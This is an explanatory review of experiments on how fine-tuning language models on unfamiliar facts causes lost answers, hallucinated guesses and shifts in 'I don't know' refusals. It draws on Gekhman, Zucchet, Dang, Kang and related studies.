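Two checks support the sorting. After fine-tuning, no version of the model in the comparison of categories answered more than 3.2 per cent of the Unknown test questions correctly, so the model knew few answers that the prompts had failed to bring out. Gekhman and colleagues also read 100 answers that failed the exact match. Ninety were wrong, six were paraphrases of the right answer, and four were right but more or less specific than the reference.

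### Late learning and late damage

Every training set had 6,142 questions from the same 12 relations in the same proportions. Gekhman and colleagues varied the share of Unknown facts and filled the rest of each set with facts from the three known categories. They updated all the model's weights for 50 passes over the data, in batches of 128, which took about 48 steps per pass. By the end, which they call convergence, the model answered every training question correctly. They also recorded its accuracy at early stopping, the pass with the best score on a separate development set. Early stopping came after 5 to 10 passes.

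The model fitted known facts much sooner than unknown ones. On a training set split evenly between the two, development accuracy peaked when the model had fitted most of the known facts and only a few of the unknown ones. Accuracy then declined as the model fitted the rest.

The model learns unknown facts more slowly even though they push hardest in the one-step formula. An unknown answer starts with a probability near zero and has to overtake the model's current guesses. Known facts also help one another, since the model mostly has to learn the expected form of answer from them. Unknown facts require different answers for similar subjects, so a step toward Greece for one town partly undoes a step toward Spain for another. This explanation is a conjecture from the formula. Gekhman and colleagues conclude only that models struggle to learn new facts through fine-tuning.

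Models trained on sets with more unknown facts were less accurate on the test questions at every length of training. The sets were a fixed size, so those with more unknown facts also had fewer known ones, and that alone could have lowered accuracy. To separate the two effects, Gekhman and colleagues deleted the unknown facts from each set and trained again on the remainder. At early stopping, this made almost no difference, so the unknown facts had been neutral. At convergence, the model trained on the full set did worse than the model trained on the known facts alone, and the gap grew with the share of unknown facts. Training for 50 passes on only known facts hardly reduced accuracy.

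Further runs each used a single category, again with 6,142 questions, and another used a mix of the categories in their natural proportions. The figures are percentages of correct answers, first at early stopping and then at convergence.

| Training facts | All test questions | HighlyKnown questions | MaybeKnown questions | WeaklyKnown questions | Unknown questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown only | 40.5 → 40.0 | 98.7 → 98.4 | 60.1 → 58.8 | 9.0 → 8.5 | 0.6 → 0.7 |
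| MaybeKnown only | 43.6 → 43.2 | 98.4 → 97.5 | 69.9 → 68.2 | 12.1 → 12.9 | 1.0 → 1.3 |
| WeaklyKnown only | 39.2 → 35.4 | 95.0 → 73.5 | 59.2 → 55.8 | 8.6 → 17.2 | 0.4 → 2.2 |
| Unknown only | 37.5 → 25.8 | 95.6 → 55.8 | 52.9 → 36.6 | 6.5 → 12.2 | 0.6 → 3.2 |
| Natural mix | 43.5 → 41.8 | 98.0 → 95.5 | 67.6 → 61.7 | 14.1 → 14.8 | 1.8 → 2.5 |

When the model was trained only on unknown facts, its accuracy on the full test of 10,481 questions fell 11.7 points between early stopping and convergence. Losses on HighlyKnown questions lowered overall accuracy by 9.4 points and losses on MaybeKnown questions lowered it by 4.2, while small gains in the other two categories raised it by 1.9. Of the 2,464 HighlyKnown questions, the model answered almost 1,000 fewer correctly at convergence than at early stopping.

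These count as lost answers because the pretrained model had answered every HighlyKnown question correctly with all ten prompts. At convergence, the model trained on unknown facts missed 44 per cent of them. The model trained on HighlyKnown facts, with the same number of questions and steps, missed 1.6 per cent.

That comparison is necessary because an answer can look lost on retesting even if training didn't affect it. A question that the model gets right 97 per cent of the time will pass all ten greedy tests about three times in four, and may still fail the next one. *Gradual Learning* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2024) sorted facts with SliCK before and after fine-tuning on MaybeKnown facts alone. In Qwen2-7B, 21 per cent of the HighlyKnown facts fell to a lower category, as did 14 per cent in LLaMA3-8B. Some facts also changed category when Li and colleagues retested the models without any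 fine-tuning, though they attribute a large part of the changes to training. A loss of a few per cent is therefore weak evidence that unknown facts in particular are to blame, but random variation in the sorting can't explain the gap between 44 and 1.6 per cent.

Training on MaybeKnown facts, rather than the best-known ones, gave the highest overall accuracy, almost entirely because the model learned to answer other MaybeKnown questions more reliably. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (2024) reports a seemingly conflicting result. For facts that a model knows less well, training on similar little-known facts is worse than training on a different set of better-known ones. Gekhman's WeaklyKnown questions fit both findings, depending on when training stops. At early stopping, accuracy on these questions was 12.1 per cent after training on MaybeKnown facts and 8.6 per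 cent after training on WeaklyKnown facts. By convergence, training on WeaklyKnown facts gave higher accuracy on these questions, but it had lowered accuracy on HighlyKnown questions by 21.5 points.

Gekhman and colleagues tested only PaLM 2-S, but Kaplan and colleagues later found the same late decline in newer Qwen and Llama models. In the case they report in most detail, the decline was about 15 points from a peak of 93 per cent.

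### A straight line through the losses

To relate test accuracy to what the model had learned, Gekhman and colleagues collected readings after every pass for every training set and fitted a straight line:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known facts fitted ÷ 6,142) − 8.3 × (unknown facts fitted ÷ 6,142)

The line accounts for 86 per cent of the variation in accuracy among the readings (R² = 0.86). For a training set of half known and half unknown facts, it gives an accuracy of 36.9 + 7.3 × 0.5, or about 40.6 per cent, when the model has fitted only the known half. Fitting the unknown half as well lowers this by 8.3 × 0.5, to 36.4 per cent.

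Gekhman and colleagues measured this case in another experiment and found 43.0 per cent at early stopping and 38.8 per cent at convergence. Both figures are about 2.4 points above the line, but the 4.2-point drop between them matches the line's prediction.

The line is less accurate for a set made only of unknown facts, where it predicts 28.6 per cent at convergence, against a measured 25.8. It predicts a gap of 7.8 points between the half-and-half set and the all-unknown one, but the measured gap is 13.0. Known facts in the training set seem to protect more than the line predicts.

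At this slope, the model loses about 0.08 points, or nine of the 10,481 test questions, for every 61 unknown facts it learns. That is roughly one right answer lost for every seven unknown facts. The ratio would change with a longer or shorter test, so it describes this experiment and not models in general.

A line fitted across training passes can't establish on its own that learning unknown facts causes the decline, because the passes in which the model has learned the most unknown facts are also the latest ones. The runs trained on a single category of facts are better evidence, since the model trained on HighlyKnown facts went through just as many steps and barely declined.

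Gekhman and colleagues also held back 12 relations from training. They dropped five that resembled trained ones, such as place of death, which is close to place of birth. The remaining seven ask, for example, who owns a thing, who wrote it, who performed it and who founded it. On these questions the fitted line was

accuracy = 36.2 + 3.2 × (known facts fitted ÷ 6,142) − 3.0 × (unknown facts fitted ÷ 6,142)

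with an R² of 0.95. For the half-and-half set it gives 37.8 per cent with only the known half fitted and 36.3 with both. The largest drop was about 6 points, compared with 14 on the trained relations. So learning where one unfamiliar town lies can cost a model its knowledge of who founded some company.

Gekhman and colleagues take this as evidence that the model learns the behaviour of giving answers that its own knowledge doesn't support. Weak coupling between all short factual questions would produce the same result. A pure habit of inventing answers should affect questions about founders about as much as questions about birthplaces, but the harm shrinks to about a third on the unseen relations. The benefit of known facts also shrinks, to a little under half. Part of the effect must therefore depend on how similar the questions are.

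### Stopping early, filtering, and "I don't know"

The harm came late in training, so stopping when accuracy on development questions peaked avoided most of it. Removing the unknown facts beforehand did too. Gekhman and colleagues point out that stopping early may work less well when a training set mixes many tasks, because the best time to stop differs between tasks. Filtering takes a lot of computation. It needs 170 answers per question, and they generated more than 15 million answers to sort their full dataset. It is also hard to apply to long responses, which may contain several facts and can't be graded by exact match.

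They tried a third measure on the half-and-half set. They kept the unknown questions but replaced every target answer with "I don't know". Their results give accuracy only on the questions that the model chose to answer, 61.8 per cent, which is not comparable with the ordinary model's accuracy on all questions. Converting everything to shares of all test questions gives this:

| Training set and moment | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
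|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers, early stopping | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| Original answers, convergence | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know" for unknown facts, early stopping | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| "I don't know" for unknown facts, convergence | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

The change cut wrong answers by more than half. It also reduced the decline in right answers between early stopping and convergence from 4.2 points to 1.9. Both runs used the same unfamiliar subjects, so much of the late damage came from fitting thousands of separate new answers.

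"I don't know" is itself an answer that the model certainly learned in training and carries over to held-out questions, which Gekhman and colleagues don't discuss. The model declined 41 per cent of the test questions, but only 33 per cent are Unknown. So it declined at least 8 per cent of the test questions despite having produced their answers at least once during the sorting. Some of these were probably WeaklyKnown, and it would have missed most of those anyway. But the share of all test questions it answered correctly was also 6.7 points lower than with ordinary training, so the phrase probably displaced some correct answers.

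### Were the wrong answers copied?

The published results don't allow such tracing for the ordinary runs. Gekhman and colleagues measured how often answers matched the reference, but didn't analyse what the fine-tuned model wrote in place of a lost answer. They also say that their measure doesn't distinguish between a model that has forgotten a fact altogether and one that still stores it but fails to produce it.

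A model that used to place Milan in Italy might now reuse Greece or fall back on a default guess. Or training might only make Italy less likely than the model's old second choice, perhaps Switzerland. All three have the same effect on accuracy.

A model that copies an answer from training could sometimes be right on the test set. Gekhman and colleagues report that they filtered the training questions so that no subject or object appears in both sets, which would make any whole answer copied from training wrong. But the filter removed only 2.1 per cent of the training questions, and nearly 1,000 test questions and 7,890 of the available training questions ask which country something is in, so many countries almost certainly occur as answers in both sets.

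The closest evidence on copying comes from a different kind of training. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA on between 1 and 3,000 unknown facts. They tested it on about 21,000 questions and compared each question's category before and after fine-tuning. In almost every setting, more facts moved to a worse category than to a better one. They report that when certain entities dominate the training data, the model falls back on a few overrepresented answers. That looks like a default guess, but the finding concerns lopsided training sets and doesn't show how many of the lost answers were replaced this way.

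*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) includes an error analysis with the design needed for this question, although it covers models learning new relations, not losing old facts. It checks 37,571 wrong answers from 757 fine-tuned models against several candidate explanations, including the most frequent answer in the fine-tuning set and the answer the model gave before fine-tuning. An explanation accounts for an error only if it predicts the exact answer the model gave, and where several do, the analysis divides the credit among them.

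It also sets two baselines. One replaces each wrong answer with a random wrong label. The other shuffles one model's wrong answers among its errors, which tests whether an explanation fits particular questions or only predicts a popular answer. Shuffling can't test the most frequent training answer as an explanation, because that answer is the same for every question, so the random-label baseline is used instead.

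For Gekhman's lost answers, the same analysis would need to use the model's second choice before fine-tuning as the candidate, because its first choice on a HighlyKnown question is already correct.

### When old facts go first

With real facts, it is hard to know exactly what a model has learned, so later experimenters have used invented people. Gekhman and colleagues considered invented facts but decided against them. They argue that in real cases a model usually knows the subject but not the particular fact, whereas an invented subject is entirely new to it. Giving a real subject an invented answer would instead test how a model replaces old knowledge.

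Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, accepted that limitation for the sake of control. They trained a small language model from scratch on the biographies of 64,000 invented people, each with a unique name and six attributes, such as birthplace, university and employer. They then continued training it on biographies of new people. The biographies are running text, not question-answer pairs, but predicting the employer's name after "currently works for" requires the same kind of recall as answering a question.

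They compared the model's loss with that of an ideal model that knows how common each attribute value is but nothing about any individual. With 30 equally common birthplaces, for instance, this baseline loss would be the natural logarithm of 30, or about 3.4. On people it had never seen, the trained model had a higher loss than the baseline because it confidently predicted wrong values. It therefore began fine-tuning with large residuals on every new person.

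The model's recall of the original people then collapsed within the first few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Training on more new people made the collapse worse. The model learned the new facts with longer training. Mixing old biographies into the new ones helped it recover part of what it had lost, but didn't prevent the initial collapse. The model still predicted some old attributes correctly even when its loss was close to the baseline.

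The order of events was different in Gekhman's experiment, where PaLM 2-S reached its best development accuracy after 5 to 10 passes, or roughly 240 to 480 steps, and its accuracy then fell as it fitted the unknown facts. Zucchet and colleagues' model lost a large part of what it knew over a similar number of steps. If the order of events in their model were general, stopping early would protect much less than Gekhman's results suggest.

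The two findings may conflict less than they seem. In Gekhman's runs, the model was also learning the answer format in its first passes through the data, and gains from this would hide early losses. There are signs of such losses in the table. At early stopping, the model trained on unknown facts already scored 95.6 per cent on HighlyKnown questions, against 98.7 for the model trained on HighlyKnown facts.

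Counting fitted facts also misses the early effects of training, because a fact counts as fitted only once its answer is the model's top answer. In the Bergadena example, the model's top answer for Bergadena was still Italy after one training step, so the new fact was not yet fitted. But that step had already made Italy less likely as the answer for Milan.

The models also differ. Zucchet and colleagues trained their small model on only one kind of text, and every new person has the same six types of attribute as every old one, so the model's couplings are probably strong. They don't test this or compare different learning rates with Gekhman's setting.

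One of their further experiments complicates the argument from residuals. They trained a model on data about 128,000 people, 8,000 of whom appeared much more often than the rest, and it reached about 50 per cent accuracy on the rarer people. Fine-tuning on those rarer people raised this to almost 70 per cent without any rapid collapse. Many of the residuals must have been large, because the model had been getting half of these attributes wrong. A large residual seems to do less damage on a name that appeared in pretraining than on a new one, perhaps because pretraining has already given the old name a distinct internal representation.

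Zucchet and colleagues conclude that new facts mainly corrupt the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and hold much of the stored knowledge. Attention layers move information between tokens, for example from a person's name to the position where the model predicts the employer, and their attention patterns stayed stable throughout fine-tuning. A tiny network with one hidden layer and no attention, trained to link 8,192 random keys to 30 values, also reproduced the main results when the researchers added new pairs.

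### One kind of fact at a time

Gekhman's training sets mix all 12 relations, so every relation has its share of unknown facts. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (November 2025), Dang, Hu and colleagues separated the kinds of fact. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university major and a university. Before fine-tuning, they continued pretraining Qwen2.5-1.5B on biographies of 2,000 of these people. Half of the 2,000 supplied known facts for the fine-tuning questions, and the other half supplied the test questions. The remaining 1,000 people stayed unknown to the model.

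The comparison model trained only on questions about known people. In each of four variants, Dang and colleagues replaced all the training questions of one kind with questions about unknown people and left the other three kinds alone. They also tested every model on 1,000 real questions from EntityQuestions that the original Qwen model knew at least fairly well. After three passes, the percentages of correct answers were these:

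| Kind with unknown training facts | Birth year | Death year | Major | University | Real questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.9 | 65.0 | 51.9 | 44.2 | 19.9 |
| Birth year | 25.2 | 61.8 | 51.3 | 43.0 | 17.9 |
| Death year | 52.1 | 32.2 | 51.1 | 42.6 | 16.8 |
| Major | 53.9 | 62.7 | 24.4 | 44.5 | 16.5 |
| University | 52.8 | 63.5 | 50.8 | 17.9 | 14.3 |

On the kind of question with unknown training facts, accuracy was on average 54 per cent lower than in the comparison model. On the other three kinds it was less than 3 per cent lower, but each of these still had known training facts, which helped preserve accuracy. The real questions are therefore a better test of how far the loss of accuracy spreads. Accuracy on them was on average 18 per cent lower, a fall of only 2 to 6 percentage points because the comparison model answered only a fifth of them correctly.

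Dang and colleagues found a similar pattern with real facts, using four relations from EntityQuestions (capitals, occupations, headquarters and languages) and 500 training questions for each. Accuracy fell by 37 per cent on the relation with unknown facts, 3 per cent on the other three and 7 per cent on the wider set of real questions. They also repeated the test with invented people on other models, where accuracy on the affected kind of question fell by between 50 per cent (Llama-3.2-1B) and 81 per cent (Qwen3-8B).

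These falls are differences between two fine-tuned models, so they may not all be lost answers. A model trained on questions about known majors also gets practice in turning a biography into an answer about a major, which a model trained only on unknown majors misses. Some of the gap between 51.9 and 24.4 could therefore be improvement that the second model never made. Separating this from lost answers would require asking each model the test questions before fine-tuning as well.

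The same doubt affects a result about timing. The fall on the affected kind was already 52 per cent after one pass, and it was 49 per cent after 20. The model had fitted only about half of its unknown training facts after three passes, and it needed 20 to fit more than 95 per cent. The damage didn't grow with the number of facts learned, although Gekhman's line implies that it should. This resembles the early collapse that Zucchet and colleagues saw, unless most of the fall after one pass is due to missing practice.

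Dang and colleagues then varied the share of unknown facts within one kind from 5 to 100 per cent. In one version, the rest of that kind's questions were still about known people. Accuracy fell slowly at first and then sharply once unknown facts dominated, much as the all-unknown set did worse than Gekhman's straight line predicts. In the other version, they removed the known questions of that kind, and even a small number of unknown facts did severe damage. The one-step formula suggests that known questions limit the damage because, when training on unknown facts starts to spoil the model's answers to them, their residuals grow and correct those answers. This also helps the model answer similar held-out questions.

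The order of the questions also matters. Dang and colleagues trained models on unknown facts of all four kinds and added known facts only at the end, a method they call KnownPatch. When known facts made up 20 per cent of the data, accuracy on the invented people came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Shuffling the same questions worked less well. The method also helped with a kind of fact missing from the final known questions, so its benefit does not come only from rehearsing the kind being tested.

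They explain the damage differently from Zucchet and colleagues. As the share of unknown facts rose, the model paid less attention to the person's name when it produced the answer, and accuracy fell too. When they added a penalty that kept the attention layers' outputs close to their original values, accuracy fell much less on the affected kind and on the real questions. This intervention is stronger evidence than a correlation. But the penalty limits how much the whole model can change, and it also lowered accuracy by about 4 per cent when all the training facts were known.

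The difference in training format may explain part of the disagreement about attention. Zucchet and colleagues continued training on biographies of the same form, so the attention patterns could stay as they were. Dang and colleagues switched from biographies to questions, so their model had to learn what to attend to in a new kind of text.

Their last experiments tested which other questions lost accuracy. Besides direct questions, they wrote 12 reasoning tasks, such as giving the year of the tenth anniversary of a person's death. When the training examples for that task used unknown people, accuracy on it dropped from 67.7 to 9.1 per cent. Accuracy on the two other tasks about death years hardly changed. On average, accuracy fell more on direct questions about the same facts than on other reasoning tasks, and the direct questions also shared more of their words with the task trained on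 unknown people.

To separate the effects of wording and meaning, Dang and colleagues rewrote each task in several ways. They then trained on the original version, using examples about unknown people, and measured how far accuracy fell on each version.

| Test version compared with the trained task | Shared tokens | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Identical task | 100% | 25.6% |
| Similar wording, same meaning | 97% | 18.8% |
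| Similar wording, different meaning | 89% | 16.6% |
| Different wording, same meaning | 62% | 6.7% |
| Different wording, different meaning | 52% | 5.9% |

About two thirds of the damage carried over to a question with similar wording but a different meaning, such as one that asks whether a birth year is even instead of odd, which changes the right answer every time. About a quarter carried over to a question with the same meaning in different words.

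## How unfamiliar training examples set the guess on unfamiliar questions

Dang and colleagues tested facts that the model had learned before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning could make it get those facts wrong. When the model never knew the answer, fine-tuning can still affect which wrong answer it gives. Kang and colleagues propose that the model learns a blind guess from the training questions it can't answer, then gives the same guess on new questions it can't answer. To test this, they changed the targets of the unfamiliar training questions and kept the other training details fixed. In every experiment, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B with LoRA.

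### Scoring unfamiliarity

Before fine-tuning, Kang and colleagues show the pretrained model a few worked examples from the same task, ask it the question, and measure how badly it does. For MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions on academic and professional subjects, the score is minus the log-probability of the correct letter. They call a question unfamiliar if the score is above 0.36, which means the model gives the correct letter a probability below about 70 per cent. For TriviaQA, a set of short trivia questions, they sample 12 answers and call a question unfamiliar if more than six are wrong.

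These cut-offs are much looser than the SliCK rule for unknown facts. A trivia question that the model gets right five times out of 12 still counts as unfamiliar. The MMLU score also rates a model that is sure of the wrong letter as badly as one that has no idea, but the argument for a blind guess applies only when the model has no idea.

### Why the best blind guess copies the answer frequencies

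Suppose a training set contains 1,000 unfamiliar multiple-choice questions. The correct answer is B for 400 of them, and A, C and D for 200 each. If the model can extract nothing useful from these questions, it has to give all of them the same four probabilities. Its average loss is then

loss = −(0.2 log p_A + 0.4 log p_B + 0.2 log p_C + 0.2 log p_D)

In general, if answer i has frequency f_i among the unfamiliar questions and the model gives it probability p_i, the average loss is the cross-entropy −Σ f_i log p_i. It splits into two parts:

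−Σ f_i log p_i = −Σ f_i log f_i + Σ f_i log(f_i / p_i)

The first part doesn't depend on the guess. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative and is zero only when every p_i equals f_i. The guess with the lowest loss therefore gives 40 per cent to B and 20 per cent each to A, C and D.

| Guess for A, B, C, D | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.386 |
| 0.20, 0.40, 0.20, 0.20 | 1.332 |
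| 0.10, 0.70, 0.10, 0.10 | 1.524 |
| 0.01, 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 | 2.775 |

Gradient descent reaches the same guess through the residuals. If the model starts at 25 per cent for each letter, each of the 400 questions with answer B pushes B up by 0.75, and each of the other 600 pushes it down by 0.25. The pushes total 300 up and 150 down, so B rises. At 40 per cent, the 400 questions push B up by 0.6 each and the other 600 push it down by 0.4 each. Both totals are 240, so B stops moving.

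If a tester always took the model's most likely answer, that answer would be B on every unfamiliar question, although B was correct for only 40 per cent of the unfamiliar training questions. If the correct test answers were spread evenly over the four letters, the model would get 25 per cent of these questions right, the same as by random guessing. The tester would therefore have to look at which letters the model chose to detect the default guess.

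### Changing the letters of the unfamiliar questions

Kang and colleagues built two training sets from MMLU, each with half familiar and half unfamiliar questions. In the first, the target letters were spread evenly in both halves. In the second, the familiar half stayed even, but the unfamiliar targets were half B and half C. The account predicts that a model trained on the second set will favour B and C on new unfamiliar questions, even when the correct answer is A or D.

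On familiar test questions, both fine-tuned models favoured the correct letter on average, whether it was A, B, C or D. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's average probabilities approached 25 per cent for each letter, and the second model's approached 50 per cent each for B and C.

The second result is better evidence than the first. A model that guesses confidently but picks different letters for different questions could also average 25 per cent per letter. But a shift toward B and C on questions whose answer is A is hard to explain without the changed targets.

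But the plots also fit another explanation. Fine-tuning might make B and C more likely on every question, with a visible effect only where the model had no strong preference. Suppose it adds 2 to the logits of B and C everywhere. On a question where all four letters started equal, B and C rise to 44 per cent each and A and D fall to 6 per cent. On a familiar question where the correct answer A led by 6 logits, A falls only from 99 to 96 per cent. The model would appear to guess B or C only on unfamiliar questions, even though fine-tuning hadn't taught it to treat them differently from familiar ones.

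### Relabelling unfamiliar questions with "I don't know"

The TriviaQA experiment helps to separate these explanations, because Kang and colleagues fine-tuned three models on the same questions with different targets:

| Training targets | Familiar test questions | Unfamiliar test questions |
|---|---|---|
| The true answer to every question | Mostly correct | Increasingly wrong answers |
| "I don't know" for the unfamiliar questions, the true answer for the rest | Mostly correct | Increasingly "I don't know" |
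| "I don't know" for the same number of questions, chosen at random | "I don't know" at a steady rate | "I don't know" at the same rate |

The first two models differ only in the targets of the unfamiliar training questions, and their answers differ mainly on unfamiliar test questions. The third model is the control. If fine-tuning had only made "I don't know" slightly more likely everywhere, the third model would also have given that answer mostly on unfamiliar questions, where it has no strong competing answer. Instead, its rate of "I don't know" did not vary with unfamiliarity. The blind-guess argument predicts this, because random relabelling makes "I don't know" equally frequent among familiar and unfamiliar training questions.

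The trivia experiment only supports a claim about the kind of answer the model guesses. The true answers to thousands of trivia questions are nearly all different, so the experiment can't show whether the guesses match how often each answer appears in the training set. Only MMLU tests that, because its questions all share the same four answer choices.

Relabelling can also reduce the number of correct answers. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, report a test in which the training target became "I don't know" wherever the original model had answered wrongly. Accuracy fell from 45.05 to 28.57 per cent on TriviaQA and from 24.65 to 15.93 per cent on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. This resembles Gekhman's result, where the model declined questions it could sometimes answer.

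Zhu and colleagues give two causes. First, questions with very similar internal representations receive opposite targets. They found that many questions labelled "I don't know" had a cosine similarity above 0.97 to a question that kept its original answer. A training step on the first question then raises the probability of "I don't know" for the second, so the phrase spreads through the coupling as a reused answer between neighbouring questions. Second, the labels go out of date during training. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct only on the MMLU questions it answered best, and its probability for the correct letter then rose on 69 per cent of the questions where it had been below one half. A model trained on labels set before training would have learned to refuse many questions that it was becoming able to answer.

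Kang's plots and Zhu's figures are compatible if most of the harm occurs on partly familiar questions. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation covers entirely unfamiliar questions and that partly familiar ones need a more detailed account.

### The same refusals in different company

If the default guess depends on the mix of targets among unfamiliar examples, the same set of "I don't know" examples should work less well when the rest of the training set also contains material beyond the model's knowledge. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler et al., 2026) reports a similar test, using long answers instead of short ones.

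Becker and colleagues started from Qwen3-4B-Base and conversations that volunteers wrote for the Open Assistant project. A second model split each response into single claims and wrote five factual questions about each claim. The base model answered every question twice. A claim counted as known if at least two questions got an answer that supported it and at most two got one that contradicted it. They then built three training sets, each with 302 refusals and 1,777 ordinary responses to the same prompts. The sets differed in the share of known claims that the ordinary responses kept. They tested each model by asking for biographies of 500 people and descriptions of 500 other entities, about half of which have no Wikipedia page.

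| Known claims in the ordinary responses | Refusals on 500 biographies | Biography claims that the evidence supported | Refusals on 500 other entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% | 97 |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% | 45 |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% | 22 |

The blind-guess account can explain the drop from 214 refusals to 4. In the first set, the second model removed every unknown claim from the responses and substituted a refusal only when too little was left, so refusals were the only targets for prompts the fine-tuned model lacked the knowledge to answer. In the last set, up to 1,777 ordinary responses also contained unknown claims, so refusals could make up as little as 15 per cent of the examples that went beyond the model's knowledge. A model that gives the most likely kind of response would then almost never refuse.

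Becker and colleagues ran the comparison on one base model and one dataset. Responses averaged 16.5 claims in the first set and 12.6 in the last, but shorter responses alone seem unlikely to cause a fifty-fold drop in refusals. Their full method, Recall Rewrite, removes unknown claims from the training responses. It also made the model refuse 30 of 541 prompts, mostly creative-writing tasks, in an instruction-following test, so the refusals weren't confined to unfamiliar facts.

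*Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues* (2026) reports the opposite change in a model that answers questions about video. The original Qwen3-VL-8B refused most questions in a dataset that asks what a person in a clip will do next. After fine-tuning on 147 targets from outside that dataset, each stating a guess from partial evidence, it guessed on 73.7 per cent of the questions, and correct guesses rose from 0.3 to 24.3 per cent of all questions. A small number of targets can evidently change how a model responds when it is unsure. But many of the guesses were right, so the clips must have contained useful evidence, which a blind guess does not use.

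### Rewards instead of target answers

Kang and colleagues extend the argument to reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. For unfamiliar questions, the best blind guess is then the response with the highest average reward.

They compared two reward schemes. Both gave +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, but the first gave −3 for declining to answer and the second gave 0. A random guess among four letters scores 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3, or −1.75 on average. That is better than declining under the first scheme but worse under the second, where answering is better only if the model has more than a 60 per cent chance of being right. As these averages predict, when questions became less familiar, the first scheme led to random guesses and the second to more refusals, on both MMLU and TriviaQA.

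Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most published evaluations resemble the first scheme, because they penalise uncertain responses and so reward guessing.

Reinforcement learning, however, favours always giving the most common answer, whereas supervised fine-tuning favours guessing answers in proportion to their frequencies. In the example with 400 answers of B, choosing B every time would give an average reward of −1.0, while guessing in proportion to the frequencies would give −1.6.

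The same thing happens to reward models, which predict how good a response is and supply the rewards when checking every response would cost too much. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to judge whether an answer was correct. Half of the familiar training examples had correct answers. The reward model tended to rate answers to unfamiliar questions as correct, whether or not they were, if all the unfamiliar training examples had correct answers, and as wrong if they all had wrong answers.

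Kang and colleagues expected unearned approval to do more harm, since it teaches the language model to invent. They therefore trained a "conservative" reward model on responses sampled from Llama 2 7B itself, which are mostly false where the model lacks knowledge, so that low scores become the default there. The standard reward model learned from GPT-3.5 responses to the same prompts. An automatic fact-checker, FActScore, labelled the responses, with +2 for each true fact and −3 for each false one. These were the average shares of true facts in the resulting models' texts:

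| Training method | Biographies | Film and book plots |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Reinforcement learning, standard reward model | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Reinforcement learning, conservative reward model | 0.64 | 0.80 |

The conservative version stated about as many true facts as the other models and far fewer false ones. For example, when asked about the puppet show *Sam and Friends*, the supervised model described a yellow dog and his owner Jimmy, while the conservative version called it a series of short films with puppets.

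However, only the conservative reward model was trained on text much like the text it later scored, so some of the improvement may come from that match rather than from the low default. FActScore was also used both to train the reward models and to grade the final texts, so any systematic errors it makes would favour models trained to score well on it.

### Unfamiliarity as a shared feature

A training step on the Bergadena question affected the answer about Milan because the model's representations of the two overlapped. The same step would hardly affect a question about chemistry. But a default guess can spread between unrelated subjects if the model represents unfamiliar questions in a partly similar way. Training then pushes the model toward the same guess on a question about an obscure town and one about an obscure enzyme.

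Suppose any two unfamiliar questions have an overlap of only 0.1. On the 1,000 questions above, starting from even probabilities, the pushes toward B exceed those against it by 150. A new unfamiliar question therefore gets a net push toward B of 0.1 × 150 = 15, before multiplying by the learning rate. One closely related training question with an overlap of 0.7 pushes the new question toward the training question's answer by only 0.7 × 0.75, or about 0.5. Many weak overlaps can thus outweigh a strong one if their pushes point the same way. The shared push disappears once the guess matches the frequencies, but the related question keeps pushing until the model has learned its answer. An unfamiliar question with a close neighbour in the training set could therefore end up with that neighbour's answer instead of the default guess.

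This is still a conjecture, and Kang's plots can't test it because they group test questions by unfamiliarity, not by subject. A direct test would be to skew the answers to the unfamiliar law questions in the training set toward B, then check whether the model also prefers B on unfamiliar chemistry questions.

The blind guess in Kang's formula ignores the question, which can't be quite right for ordinary questions. Even a model that knows nothing about a person can tell whether a question asks for a country or a year. Suppose half of the unfamiliar questions ask for a country and half for a year, with four equally common answers each. A guess that ignores the question is spread over all eight answers and has a loss of log 8, or 2.08. A guess that uses the kind of question is spread over four answers and has a loss of log 4, or 1.39. A separate default for each kind of question therefore gives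 a lower loss. MMLU can't show this because all its questions have the same four possible answers.

Two findings from invented biographies fit this refinement. Zucchet and colleagues found that, early in training from scratch, their model's loss plateaued at a baseline that requires knowing only how common each value of an attribute is. The length of this plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people. Dang and colleagues found a drop in attention to the person's name, which should make the model process questions with the same wording but different names more similarly and give more similar answers.

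Zucchet's model stopped making the frequency guess about new people, and began giving confident wrong answers, as soon as it learned facts about the people in its training data. One possible reason is that by then it was learning every person in the training data, so hedging no longer lowered the loss on any example. If so, a default guess that supervised fine-tuning creates might also weaken once the model has memorised the unfamiliar examples, as Gekhman's models had after 50 passes. Kang and colleagues don't test this.

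*Does This Look Familiar to You?* (2025) reports that training on unfamiliar data helped with multiple-choice and reading-comprehension tasks, where answers are short, but did worse than familiar or randomly chosen data on news summaries. Training on unfamiliar data also gave predictions with higher entropy, meaning that the model spread its probability over more answers, as it would if it were guessing blindly among evenly distributed answer letters. Kaplan and colleagues consider several explanations of forgetting but count only lost answers, so their results don't show what the model guesses by default.

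### Does a fine-tuned model still represent not knowing?

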